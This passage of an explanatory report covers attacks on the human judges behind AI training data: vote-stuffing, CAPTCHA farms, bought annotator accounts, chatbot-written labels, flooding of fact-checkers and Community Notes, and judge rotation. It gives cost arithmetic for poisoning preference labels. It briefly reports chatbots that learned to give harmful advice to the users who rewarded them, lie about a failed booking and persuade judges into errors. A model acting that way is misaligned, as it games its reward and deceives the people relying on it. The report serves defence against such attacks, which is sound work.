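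An adversary can make the pattern of false votes harder to see by spreading them among many people or mixing them with honest ones. Either way, each account contributes fewer false votes. If half of an account's votes have to be honest, the adversary needs twice as many votes to record the same number of false ones. Detection can therefore make an attack take more work even when it doesn't find every account.

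Honest people also act alike. Thousands of subscribers may report the same annoying newsletter on the same morning, and the 4chan users who rated CNN's app may have been real people with their own accounts, whom a search for bots would miss. With so many users, even rare mistakes affect many people. If the 0.17% rate that Ramachandran and colleagues reported is the share of honest accounts that their method flagged, a provider with 100 million honest users would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. Ignoring their votes would do little harm, but closing their accounts would cut them off from their email. Most of the correctly flagged accounts also belong to people who did nothing wrong except lose control of a password.

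### Limiting the influence of each account

Bursztein's other main recommendation is to stop a small group of users from supplying a large part of the training data. A developer can limit how many votes it accepts from each account, or give each additional vote less weight. If an account's first vote had a weight of 1, its second ½, its third ⅓ and so on, 100 votes would have a total weight of about 5.

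How well a limit on votes per account works depends on how many accounts the adversary has. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, found that a few of Yahoo's email users labelled a great many messages while most labelled hardly any. A limit therefore discards honest votes too. Suppose 20 users cast 30 honest votes each and another 400 cast one each, for a total of 1,000. An adversary adds 1,000 false votes, and the developer then accepts no more than five from any account. The limit leaves 500 honest votes. It leaves only 100 false votes if the adversary used 20 accounts, but all 1,000 if the adversary spread them evenly over 200.

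| | Honest votes counted | False votes counted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Limit of five, adversary has 10 accounts | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| Limit of five, adversary has 200 accounts | 500 | 1,000 | 67% |

The limit nearly eliminates the influence of an adversary with 10 accounts, but it helps an adversary with 200 accounts, because it then removes half of the honest votes and none of the false ones. The 1.1 million accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues found could have cast 1.1 million votes under a limit of one vote per account.

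*Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, from the security company Cloudmark, describes a system that gives more weight to people whose earlier reports were accurate, so a reliable user who reports often keeps their influence. New false accounts would start with little influence. However, an adversary could build up a good record by correctly reporting other people's spam, or break into an account that already has one. Cloudmark also needs a way to judge accuracy that the adversary can't influence. Some of its reports come from honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract spam, and these reports don't depend on anybody's vote.

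Attenberg and colleagues limited each user's influence by training a personal filter for every user alongside a shared one. Someone's unusual votes mostly affect their own filter, so the shared filter learns what users have in common. On 3.2 million emails from 400,000 Yahoo users, the combination left about 30% less spam in inboxes than a shared filter alone, and helped even people who had labelled few messages or none. In a separate test on public data, the researchers made 20% or 40% of users label their mail at random. The combination still did better than the shared filter alone, provided it had enough memory.

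Random labels are a weak test of the shared filter, though, because random errors partly cancel out, while spammers all vote in the same direction. Training a separate model for each user could also be dangerous in a chatbot. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the users who rewarded it, and separate models would make that easier.

All these limits make accounts more valuable to the adversary. Bursztein says that limits on use are a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. How well the limits work therefore depends on the price of a new account. Arena's developers already used bot protection, limits on voting rates and detection of malicious users. Huang and colleagues worked with them to add login requirements and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, and estimate that the defences make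 an attack substantially more expensive. But as early as 2007, Taylor and colleagues reported that spammers had opened thousands of accounts protected by such tests by passing the puzzles to people to solve.

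## Hired humans and the lesson of CAPTCHA farms

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The puzzle should be easy for people to solve, easy for a computer to generate and mark, and hard for a computer to solve. Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type distorted letters. Later ones ask them to pick out, for example, every photo that contains a bus.

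The spammers who passed these puzzles to people in 2007 were early customers of a new industry of solving services, often called CAPTCHA farms, which pay people to answer puzzles for someone else's program.

### Buying from the farms and working for them

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied the CAPTCHA-solving industry from both sides in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). In a typical sale, a program that opens Gmail accounts in bulk reaches a CAPTCHA and sends the picture to a solving service, which charges $2 per 1,000. The service forwards the picture to a worker, who types the answer and earns $1 per 1,000. The program then enters the answer on Google's form.

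The researchers paid eight services to solve puzzles from 25 popular websites and the CAPTCHA provider reCaptcha, usually sending one every five minutes over about five months. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per 1,000. Seven of the services answered 86% to 89% of the puzzles correctly, and the eighth about 80%. The median response time was 14 seconds. The accuracy figures are approximate because the researchers treated the services' most common answer as the right one. When they checked about 1,000 puzzles by hand, this method failed for roughly 8%.

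The researchers also signed up as workers on two job sites that supplied two of the services. To avoid helping the farms, they resubmitted each puzzle to the same service as customers and gave the answer it returned. In 82 days they saw about 54,000 puzzles, most often from Microsoft. The sites paid $0.50 to $1 per 1,000 puzzles, whereas advertisements in 2007 offered up to $10. On one site, the 100 best-paid workers averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009 and $47 after the site changed its bonuses.

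Hired people could also learn new puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues made one that asked workers to find the cats among 12 photos. Workers at the most expensive service solved it 40% of the time over 12 days and improved as they went. Software was much less flexible, and a website could change its puzzle long before a program became cheaper than hired workers. The researchers calculated that a $10,000 program with 30% accuracy would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles to break even with workers at $0.50 per 1,000.

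### What machines solve now

Software can now solve most puzzles. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven solving services that charge between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. All seven succeeded in every trial against reCaptcha v2, the version with picture puzzles. Some took less than ten seconds, which suggests automation. Others took 40 to 90 seconds, which is consistent with people or a real browser solving the puzzles. Customers use the same interface either way and don't need to know which they are paying for.

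Human workers probably still matter for the hardest puzzles. *How Secure is Your Website* (2023) found that services turned to cheap labour when no known AI could solve a CAPTCHA reliably. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, only two services offered to solve hCaptcha, a rival to reCaptcha. On its hard setting, one succeeded every time and the other 58% of the time. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that human farms still charge a steady $1 to $4 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, and that one of the two job sites from the 2010 study is still operating.

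General-purpose AI models have not always been cheaper than people. *COGNITION* (2025) estimated that many recognition puzzles would cost less than 10 cents each to solve, but even at one cent each, 1,000 puzzles would cost $10. Six harder types cost ten to a hundred times more. Newer models may have changed these figures, and specialised software can avoid the fees. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, built a solver that runs on the user's own computer and reaches 85.4% accuracy across 16 kinds of object. A small, fast detector handles familiar pictures, and a larger model handles the rest. The larger model's answers train the detector, which typically learns a new kind of object after one or two encounters.

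Many websites now use systems that don't set a puzzle. reCaptcha v3 gives each visit a score based on the visitor's browser and behaviour, and the solving services beat it only 23% of the time on average. But Ousat and colleagues found that AI agents passed it consistently when they used a browser signed in to a Google account with a history of ordinary use. A newly created account wasn't enough. This gives adversaries another reason to want established accounts, including compromised ones.

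### The price of a verdict

The farm workers were human, as the CAPTCHA required, and their answers were mostly right. A developer who confirms that a judge is human still doesn't know whom the judge works for. Software now solves the puzzles too, so a CAPTCHA may not even confirm that the judge is human.

What a CAPTCHA can do is make an attack more expensive. If an adversary needs n verdicts at a price of c each, and success is worth V, the attack pays when:

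n × c < V

The same reasoning applies to opening accounts. At $1 per 1,000 puzzles, solving the CAPTCHA for a new email account costs a tenth of a cent. Motoyama and colleagues used an estimate that each spam message earns about a thousandth of a cent, so the account breaks even after 100 messages. They caution that the estimate comes from one study of a different kind of spam. A provider that closes the account after 50 messages makes the attack unprofitable, even though the attacker got past the CAPTCHA.

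The protection a CAPTCHA gives a public leaderboard can be tiny. Earlier simulations suggested that about a thousand votes could change a ranking. If a picture puzzle for each vote were the only defense, solving a thousand of them would cost at most $5 at the prices Ousat and colleagues found. Login requirements and limits on each account would have to provide most of the protection.

Now suppose that k honest judges assess each item and the majority decides. If they all choose correctly, an adversary who can add verdicts needs k + 1 false ones to win the item. For m items, the cost is:

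m × (k + 1) × c

In the worked example, 50 of 1,000 comparisons concern the pesticide. If a judge takes three minutes per comparison and costs $35 an hour, each verdict costs $1.75.

| Honest judges per item | False verdicts to win all 50 items | Adversary's cost | Developer's cost for all 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $175 | $1,750 |
| 3 | 200 | $350 | $5,250 |
| 9 | 500 | $875 | $15,750 |

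Each extra honest judge costs the developer $1,750 and the adversary only $87.50, because the developer has to protect every subject while the adversary attacks just one. These estimates of the adversary's cost are also high, because winning 26 of the 50 items would be enough to put the incomplete summary ahead, and honest judges often disagree. If nine honest judges split six to three in favour of the accurate summary, the adversary needs four false verdicts to win that item, rather than the ten it would need if all nine agreed.

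The calculation assumes that the hired judges can reach the items the adversary cares about. That is easy on a website where anyone can vote on anything. On a paid project, the adversary first has to get the judges it hired onto the project and then hope that they receive comparisons about the pesticide.

### Accounts for sale

Some people work on annotation projects under another person's name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation of the trade in accounts at Outlier, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so workers elsewhere have a reason to use an account registered there. Some buy one, while others do the work for the account's owner and split the pay. When the reporters advertised for such workers and offered 40% of the earnings, one applicant replied that an account owner in Canada already gave him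 50%.

One seller in Kenya said he obtained ten ready-to-use accounts a day. Another asked $70 for a European account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, the wage used in the table. He then demanded another $30, which the reporters paid, and another $50, which they refused. They never received the account. The sellers' claims are therefore weak evidence of how many working accounts change hands, but the trade is easy to find. According to an extract in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that illicitly sold access to AI-training accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content.

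Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. One man who managed a team of workers complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts. Identity checks establish who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Blocking accounts still helps because it raises the price of a false verdict. If an account costs $70 and lasts for 100 false verdicts, it adds 70 cents to each, which would raise the cost of outvoting three honest judges on the pesticide from $350 to $490.

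The buyers in this investigation wanted wages, and nothing in it suggests they were trying to change what a model learned. But an adversary who wanted to do that could use the same market.

### Careless and fraudulent work

Annotators can also damage the labels by doing no real work. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, recounts a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine into a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply experts to train Google's AI. Internal documents described contributors who, between March 2023 and April 2024, submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Former contractors said many were paid anyway and some returned after being caught. A former manager said Scale AI once assigned 800 spammers to one team.

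Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. The documents show a problem among contributors but don't establish how much bad work ended up in Google's training data. Stricter policing also risks banning workers by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes company spreadsheets that labelled some workers as "cheating", and documents naming others whom Scale AI had "mistakenly banned".

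Annotators who click at random do less harm to a reward model than annotators with an agenda. If 20% of verdicts come from people choosing at random between two answers, about half of those verdicts will be wrong, so the error rate is about 10%. Random errors at that rate weaken the reward model's preferences but don't reverse them.

Deliberate sabotage is more dangerous. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had trained models for several AI companies and who sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose and sometimes chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. That is probably right for sabotage spread over all subjects, but the same person could do much more damage by choosing the worst answer on one subject that few others judged.

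### Annotators who pass the work to a chatbot

Cox found that companies had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors he interviewed, said it prohibits the practice and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. The people who check this work are told to avoid AI-detection software, described in their guidance as unreliable, and to look for an overall pattern. They are also told not to explain their suspicions, because that would help workers hide their use of AI.

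Cox gives no rate, and the best recent measurements come from surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. In a five-minute survey about drones, they suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, a research recruitment site, of using AI, compared with more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rating above 98% on their platform, so a high rating was little protection against AI use.

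These rates depend on the task as well as the platform. An earlier study that Xu and Malkin cite estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to summarise text. Both studies asked people to write, and people have more reason to use a chatbot for writing than for clicking on the better of two answers. Xu and Malkin also couldn't confirm which participants had used AI, and they counted help with grammar the same as an answer written entirely by a chatbot. Their figures therefore can't be applied directly to professional annotators.

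They also tried asking 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and found no AI use among them. On Mechanical Turk, they tried disabling copy and paste, which reduced AI use but lowered the quality of the answers, perhaps because some participants struggled to answer well without the chatbot.

When annotators rely on a chatbot, the developer records an AI model's opinion as a human verdict. If ten annotators consult the same model, the developer may count ten independent judges when there is only one. The pesticide's maker could then change all ten verdicts with an argument that misleads that model, without hiring anybody.

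### Where the comparison with CAPTCHAs stops

CAPTCHA workers serve the people CAPTCHAs are meant to keep out, but they have to answer correctly because the website checks each answer immediately and customers don't pay for wrong ones. A hired preference judge can give a false answer that nobody checks. Honest judges disagree on a quarter or more of some sets of comparisons, so a false verdict looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. A judge who lies only about the pesticide and works carefully on everything else could have an excellent record, unless the developer happened to test them on a pesticide comparison with a known answer.

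The lack of marking can also be a problem for the adversary. Someone who bribes an annotator may never see the recorded verdict, so the annotator could take the money and answer honestly. An adversary who controls the account can watch the work but has to keep the account from being blocked.

CAPTCHA farm prices are therefore a poor guide to the price of a false preference verdict. Almost anyone can solve a CAPTCHA in seconds. Judging two summaries takes longer and may require expertise, and a judge who gives a false verdict risks losing a better-paid job. But spammers need huge numbers of solved puzzles, while the pesticide's maker might need only a few dozen false verdicts, so it could afford to pay each judge far more than the normal wage. Paying the judges would probably be easier than getting them assigned to the right project.

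## Flooding the judges: campaigns aimed at fact-checkers

An adversary that can't get its own people onto a project can still influence how the existing judges spend their time. If the pesticide's maker sends a fact-checking organisation hundreds of dubious claims about other products, the staff may never reach the one about bees. The verdicts they do record can all be correct. The harm comes from claims that the staff never judge or judge in a hurry.

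Planted claims can flood fact-checkers without fooling anyone, as long as they look worth checking. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* lists flooding among five tactics that Russia and its state-linked operations have used to exploit fact-checking, and gives Operation Overload as the example.

### Operation Overload

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that sends journalists and fact-checkers fabricated stories and asks them to verify the claims. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart et al., 2024), an investigation by the Finnish company CheckFirst and the organisation Reset Tech, traced the campaign back to August 2023. The operators first posted each story on Russian-language Telegram channels, often as a video with a stolen news logo or a doctored photo of graffiti, and then on pro-Kremlin websites. Fake accounts on X pointed newsrooms to the story, and then someone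 posing as a concerned citizen emailed them links to the earlier posts. A fact-checker who followed the links would find the story in several places and might conclude that it was spreading on its own.

By June 2024, the accounts on X had targeted more than 800 organisations, and 20 organisations had given the researchers 221 emails. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped for Western bank holidays. According to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of the third report in the series, the investigators recorded over 700 more emails and nearly 600 pieces of false content from September 2024 onwards. The operators increasingly used AI and impersonated more than 180 people and institutions.

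Atanasova and colleagues concluded that the operators wanted to exhaust fact-checkers and to get them to publish debunks, which would carry the false claims to new readers. The evidence that the operators wanted publicity is fairly direct. In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails with comments on the stories. The sender said they trusted CORRECTIV's assessment and asked whether its work could be "seen by as many people as possible". That the operators wanted to exhaust fact-checkers is more of an inference, based on whom they contacted and how often.

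The researchers found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets about a sample of about 50 fakes, or roughly five per fake. Some fakes attracted dozens. Much of this work was duplicated, although readers in different countries may need an article in their own language. The count shows that the fakes attracted attention, but not which other claims fact-checkers neglected as a result.

Few people may see the fakes without this publicity. DFRLab's *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024) describes videos that each had fewer than 7,000 views and closely resembled the campaign's earlier work. A debunk in a national newspaper could easily reach more people. CheckFirst therefore urges journalists to be wary of covering isolated fakes, and to explain the wider campaign when they do. Covering fewer fakes also saves time, but people who saw a fake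 may then find no correction.

### Recognising the pattern

Fact-checkers in Southeast Europe learned to ignore most of the emails within about 18 months, according to SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*. Staff at Croatia's Faktograf took the first few for genuine enquiries. Vesna Radojević of Raskrikavanje, in Serbia, came to see them as "a pretty stereotypical bot job", always in English and full of links and words like "scandal" and "shock". Fact-checkers warned one another and soon spent much less time on the emails. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje, in Montenegro, regretted "every wasted minute", but the emails did not disrupt the newsroom's work overall. This evidence comes from a few interviews and includes no measurements of working time before and after the warnings.

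The campaign's volume may also have been too low to overwhelm anyone for long. By June 2024, CheckFirst had counted nearly 2,400 tweets aimed at the 800 organisations, an average of about three each. Some organisations received far more. *AI-powered propaganda* analyses 339 emails sent to Debunk.org, but even if they all came within a year, that is only one or two per working day.

The campaign was still running in 2026. ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) identified 269 posts over 21 days ahead of regional and local elections in Germany. The posts recycled old stories, contained basic production errors and seemed to reach few people unless the media or others amplified them. Smirnova and Meyer (2026), in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, reported 141 different videos in two months, with false claims about 53 politicians, and still presumed that one aim was to tie up fact-checkers.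 These figures don't measure the hours fact-checkers lost, so they can't confirm that the improvement in Southeast Europe has lasted or spread.

Even when a campaign's pattern is known, someone still has to find the posts. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* (2026) reports that when the same campaign targeted the Swedish elections, X acted only after researchers had flagged the content.

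### What a larger flood would do

Suppose a fact-checking organisation can check 20 claims a day and receives 30 real ones, meaning claims that are genuinely circulating, whether true or false. An adversary adds planted claims that the staff can't tell from the real ones, so they choose at random. If C is the number of checks they can do, R the number of real claims and F the number of planted ones, then whenever R + F is at least C:

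real claims checked = C × R / (R + F)

With 70 planted claims in the queue of 100, only 30 are real, so the staff check 20 × 30/100 = 6 real claims a day instead of 20. A filter that removes 90% of the planted claims leaves seven, and the staff then check 20 × 30/37, or about 16, real claims a day.

That assumes the filter takes no time. In an eight-hour day, 20 checks take 24 minutes each. If sorting takes one minute for each of the 100 claims, there is time left for fewer than 16 checks, about 13 of them on real claims. Recognising a planted email in a few seconds is therefore much more useful than recognising it after opening the links.

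Staff could also group claims that repeat the same story and check each story once. Operation Overload often reused its stories. For example, three videos about Ukrainian scammers in Israel differed mainly in the sum stolen. If the 70 planted claims were versions of 10 stories, the queue would shrink to 40 items.

| Situation | Items in the queue | Checks possible | Real claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
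| No flood | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 planted claims | 100 | 20 | 6 |
| Instant filter removes 90% of them | 37 | 20 | 16 |
| The same filter, one minute per claim | 37 | 16 | 13 |
| Planted claims grouped into 10 stories | 40 | 20 | 15 |

Grouping works almost as well as the instant filter and doesn't require anyone to decide which claims the adversary sent, but it does need reliable matching. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) describes a system that finds posts on the social network Bluesky to which an existing fact-check from X also applies. In one test, it found 70.1% of the known matches. In another, 72.6% of the matches it proposed were right, so a person would still have to check them.

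An adversary can respond to a filter by sending more planted claims. If it sent 700, 70 would get past the filter and the staff would be back to six real claims a day. AI makes it easier to send that many. The adversary might also send hundreds of crude fakes about the pesticide, until the filter discards genuine questions about it too.

Reserving some of the fact-checking capacity is a more dependable protection. If the staff use 10 of their 20 checks on claims sampled from what people are seeing, emails to the office can't displace those checks. To reach them, the adversary would first have to get its fakes in front of a large audience, which Operation Overload has mostly failed to do by itself.

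### Correct labels on the wrong subjects

If a developer trains a model on the organisation's verdicts, the flood also changes what the model learns about. In 100 days, the organisation produces 2,000 labels on real claims before the flood but only 600 during it, because the other 1,400 go to claims the adversary chose. If one real claim a day is about the pesticide, labels on that subject fall from about 67 to 20. The error in such estimates shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so the model's error on the pesticide would be about 1.8 times as large.

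Checking how often the model agrees with judges on held-out labels would probably not reveal the problem. A random sample of labels would mostly cover the adversary's claims, and the model has had plenty of training on claims like these, so its score could even rise.

The damage is worse if the developer treats unjudged claims as acceptable. A false claim that the pesticide is harmless to bees would then enter training as acceptable because nobody had time to check it. Flooding would produce targeted label error, concentrated on the claims the judges neglected. Meta similarly treated missing feedback as a label when it recorded chatbot messages without a heart as negative examples.

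No one appears to have published measurements of how flooding judges affects a model trained on their verdicts. The reports on Operation Overload measured emails, posts and articles, so the effect on training is an inference from those measurements and the arithmetic.

### A shortage of raters on Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, lets users help choose what gets judged. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. X displays a note if raters who normally disagree find it helpful. Ordinary users can also request notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, explain that these requests help decide which posts go to AI programs that write notes. A coordinated group could try to use requests to steer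 the programs toward particular posts, although the system considers how each person's earlier requests turned out.

Arora and colleagues found that the number of notes submitted rose by a factor of 1.59 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the total number of ratings stayed roughly the same, so ratings per note fell by 35%. AI probably caused much of the increase in notes. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, AI programs wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, while the number written by people stayed fairly stable.

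These extra notes aren't an attack, and they use raters' time well. R Street calculated that each displayed AI note required 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each displayed human note. X also limits how many notes an AI program can submit based on its score, which is the share of its recent notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A program with a score of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. An adversary would have to write many helpful notes before it could flood raters with bad ones, and its limit would fall as raters found those unhelpful.

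Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than the 10 ratings a note effectively needs to appear. The other 46% have enough ratings but not enough agreement. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health never received a verdict. Given Miller's figures, a shortage of raters was probably only part of the reason.

Even successful notes are often late. Arora and colleagues cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while half of a typical post's reposts come within about 6.25 hours. If the number of reposts still to come keeps halving at that rate, about 87% of them happen before the note appears. An adversary who can delay a verdict by a day may therefore gain nearly as much as one who prevents it. Some languages have hardly any judges to flood. *Community Notes* (2025) found 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, and in 42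 of them raters had found no note helpful.

When raters neglect a subject, that can also affect training. The largest AI writer on Community Notes uses a model to predict which posts will receive a helpful note, and works on the most promising posts first. The model is trained on whether each post received such a note, regardless of the reason. If raters were too busy to judge notes on some subject, the model could learn to predict low chances for posts about it, and raters would then see even fewer notes on that subject. Miller and colleagues' design makes this possible, but they don't report that an adversary has exploited it.

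### Coordinated attempts to remove notes

The documented campaigns on Community Notes have tried to hide particular notes instead of filling the queue. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect, and often submitted their own notes saying no correction was needed. An unusually high share of the notes on 84 posts by Conservative accounts later disappeared. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the five accounts, and some of the objections the accounts raised were correct.

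Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a more open attempt. A Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful, and about a day later the note returned to undecided status. The researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another. The appeal may not have caused the note's removal, because notes often disappear anyway. In data from November 2022 to July 2024, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared.

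*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which no helpful notes appeared once about 12% of raters consistently voted against them. Community Notes normally excludes raters who often disagree with the final result, but beyond that point the hostile raters changed the result itself. The simulation assigned hostile raters at random. A real group can concentrate on the notes it wants to hide, so it may need a much smaller share of all raters.

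X has since extended its checks for coordinated ratings. In its announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, X said that suspiciously correlated ratings no longer help a note reach helpful status. This should hinder groups that promote their own notes. It would stop groups from hiding other people's notes only if X also discounts their negative ratings. Social Media Today understood that X does this.

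## Rotating judges and keeping them unpredictable

Contributors choose which notes to rate on X, so the groups that tried to hide notes could concentrate on the ones they disliked. A developer can remove that choice by assigning each item to a judge at random. It can also rotate judges to other subjects or projects after a while, so that an outsider doesn't know for long who judges what.

The argument for doing this is:

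1. An adversary learns the habits of particular judges, or wins them over.
2. This is worth less if the adversary can't choose or predict the next judge.
3. Rotation and random assignment make the next judge hard to choose or predict.
4. They therefore make an attack less likely to succeed.

How much less likely depends on how many judges share the weakness that the adversary exploits.

### When an unpredictable judge helps

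An adversary who can choose the judge will choose one with a weakness, such as trusting any summary that cites figures, and will almost always succeed. If the developer assigns the judge at random, the adversary's chance of success is the share of judges who have that weakness. When one judge in five has it, random assignment cuts the adversary's success from nearly 100% to 20%. Random assignment doesn't help if every judge has the weakness.

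A reward model learns from many verdicts, so it also matters whether f is above or below one half. In the worked example, 50 comparisons concern the pesticide. If the developer spreads them over many judges at random, and one judge in five would wrongly choose the incomplete summary, about 10 labels will be wrong. The accurate summary will still lead by ln(40/10) = 1.39. If three judges in five would choose wrongly, about 30 labels will be wrong and the incomplete summary will lead by ln(30/20) = 0.41.

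Spreading the comparisons across many judges is as important as choosing the judges at random. If one judge in five has the weakness and the developer picks one judge at random for all 50 comparisons, there is a 20% chance that all 50 labels will be wrong. If 50 different judges each label one comparison, a wrong majority is almost impossible.

### Whether adversaries exploit particular judges

Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn to give harmful advice mainly to the 2% of users who reward it. The researchers generated 76,800 starting points for these conversations, and the chatbot learned to recognize susceptible users from their descriptions, so it didn't need to know them for long. A constant supply of new judges therefore gives little protection unless the developer also hides clues about who is judging from the policy.

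Rotating judges does not help with weaknesses they all share. In the booking task, no user could see that the booking had failed, so replacing one user with another would not have exposed the lie. The same applies to annotators who all receive a copy of the pesticide study with a page missing.

Persuasion probably falls between these cases. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, most judges made more errors after the policy was trained. This suggests that the policy had learned arguments that worked on most people, though it doesn't measure f directly. A policy in ordinary RLHF usually has no information about its next judge, so making that judge harder to predict would change little.

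A judge's habits may also change without rotation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether the same person's labels shift with their working conditions. If they do, what an adversary learned about a judge last month might be out of date. But if a tight deadline made the whole team careless, swapping one member for another would not help.

No one appears to have published a direct test of rotating annotators in preference training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) comes closest, but it studies how to monitor annotators and give them incentives to do good work. The best evidence on rotation comes from auditing, where an auditor may deal with the same company for years.

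### Rotating auditors in accounting

A company normally chooses and pays the auditors who check its accounts. The European Union requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm, in principle at least every ten years. The United States requires only a change of the partner in charge, every five years.

Supporters expect a new auditor to question things the old one had come to accept. They also expect the old one to work harder in the final year, because a successor will examine the results. Opponents reply that a new auditor doesn't know the business and may miss errors while learning it.

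The evidence on auditor rotation is almost evenly divided. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies, of which 43 were favourable to rotation, 41 unfavourable, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. Many did not observe compulsory rotation. Of the 80 that looked only at changing the audit firm, 52 came from countries that had never required it. Those studies often compared companies that had long kept the same auditor with companies that had recently changed.

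Such comparisons can confuse cause and effect. If audits are worse in the early years, the new auditor's inexperience may explain it. But companies with poor accounts may also quarrel with their auditors and change them more often, as Singer and Zhang argue in a study reported by CPA Practice Advisor (2018). They used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find a new auditor whether or not they had quarrelled with the old one. Their results were less favourable to long relationships than most earlier research.

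Studies from countries that have required companies to change audit firms tend to be more favourable to the rule, though there are clear exceptions. South Korea and Indonesia both dropped the rule, and Florio cites research in both countries that found worse audits under it and better ones after it ended. Italy has required rotation since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that new auditors there worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year, but the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. Other Italian studies found that rotation helped.

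The EU's experience with auditor rotation is also hard to interpret. EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?*, a summary of a 2026 study by Mnif and Bouassida, reports that audit quality improved after the EU's reform. But the reform introduced several other changes alongside rotation, and longer relationships between auditor and company were associated with better audits.

The effect of rotation seems to depend on how different the new judge is from the old one. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found that in Europe a new audit firm brought a fresh look, while a new partner at the same firm had less effect. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes two American studies that found little or no evidence of better audits after a change of partner. Annotators with the same trainer and guidelines may be more like partners in one firm, so rotating among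 them could leave f almost unchanged.

These studies are better evidence about new judges than about unpredictable ones, because a company knows when its auditor has to leave and normally chooses the successor. Only a few firms can audit the largest companies. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* estimates that rotation did little or nothing to reduce the dominance of the largest audit firms, although the EU had hoped it would give smaller firms more of the work.

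### Assigning auditors at random in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat went further and took the choice of auditor away from the plants being audited. Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to submit an annual pollution audit, and it already barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business.

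Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants in two industrial regions. They placed about half of them, chosen at random, in a new system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was too little to cover a proper audit at most plants.
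- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors' reports on some pollutants were mostly false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from their boiler chimneys, but when the measurements were repeated, 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

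Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest firms. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the experimenters belong to, reports that plants also cut their emissions by 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

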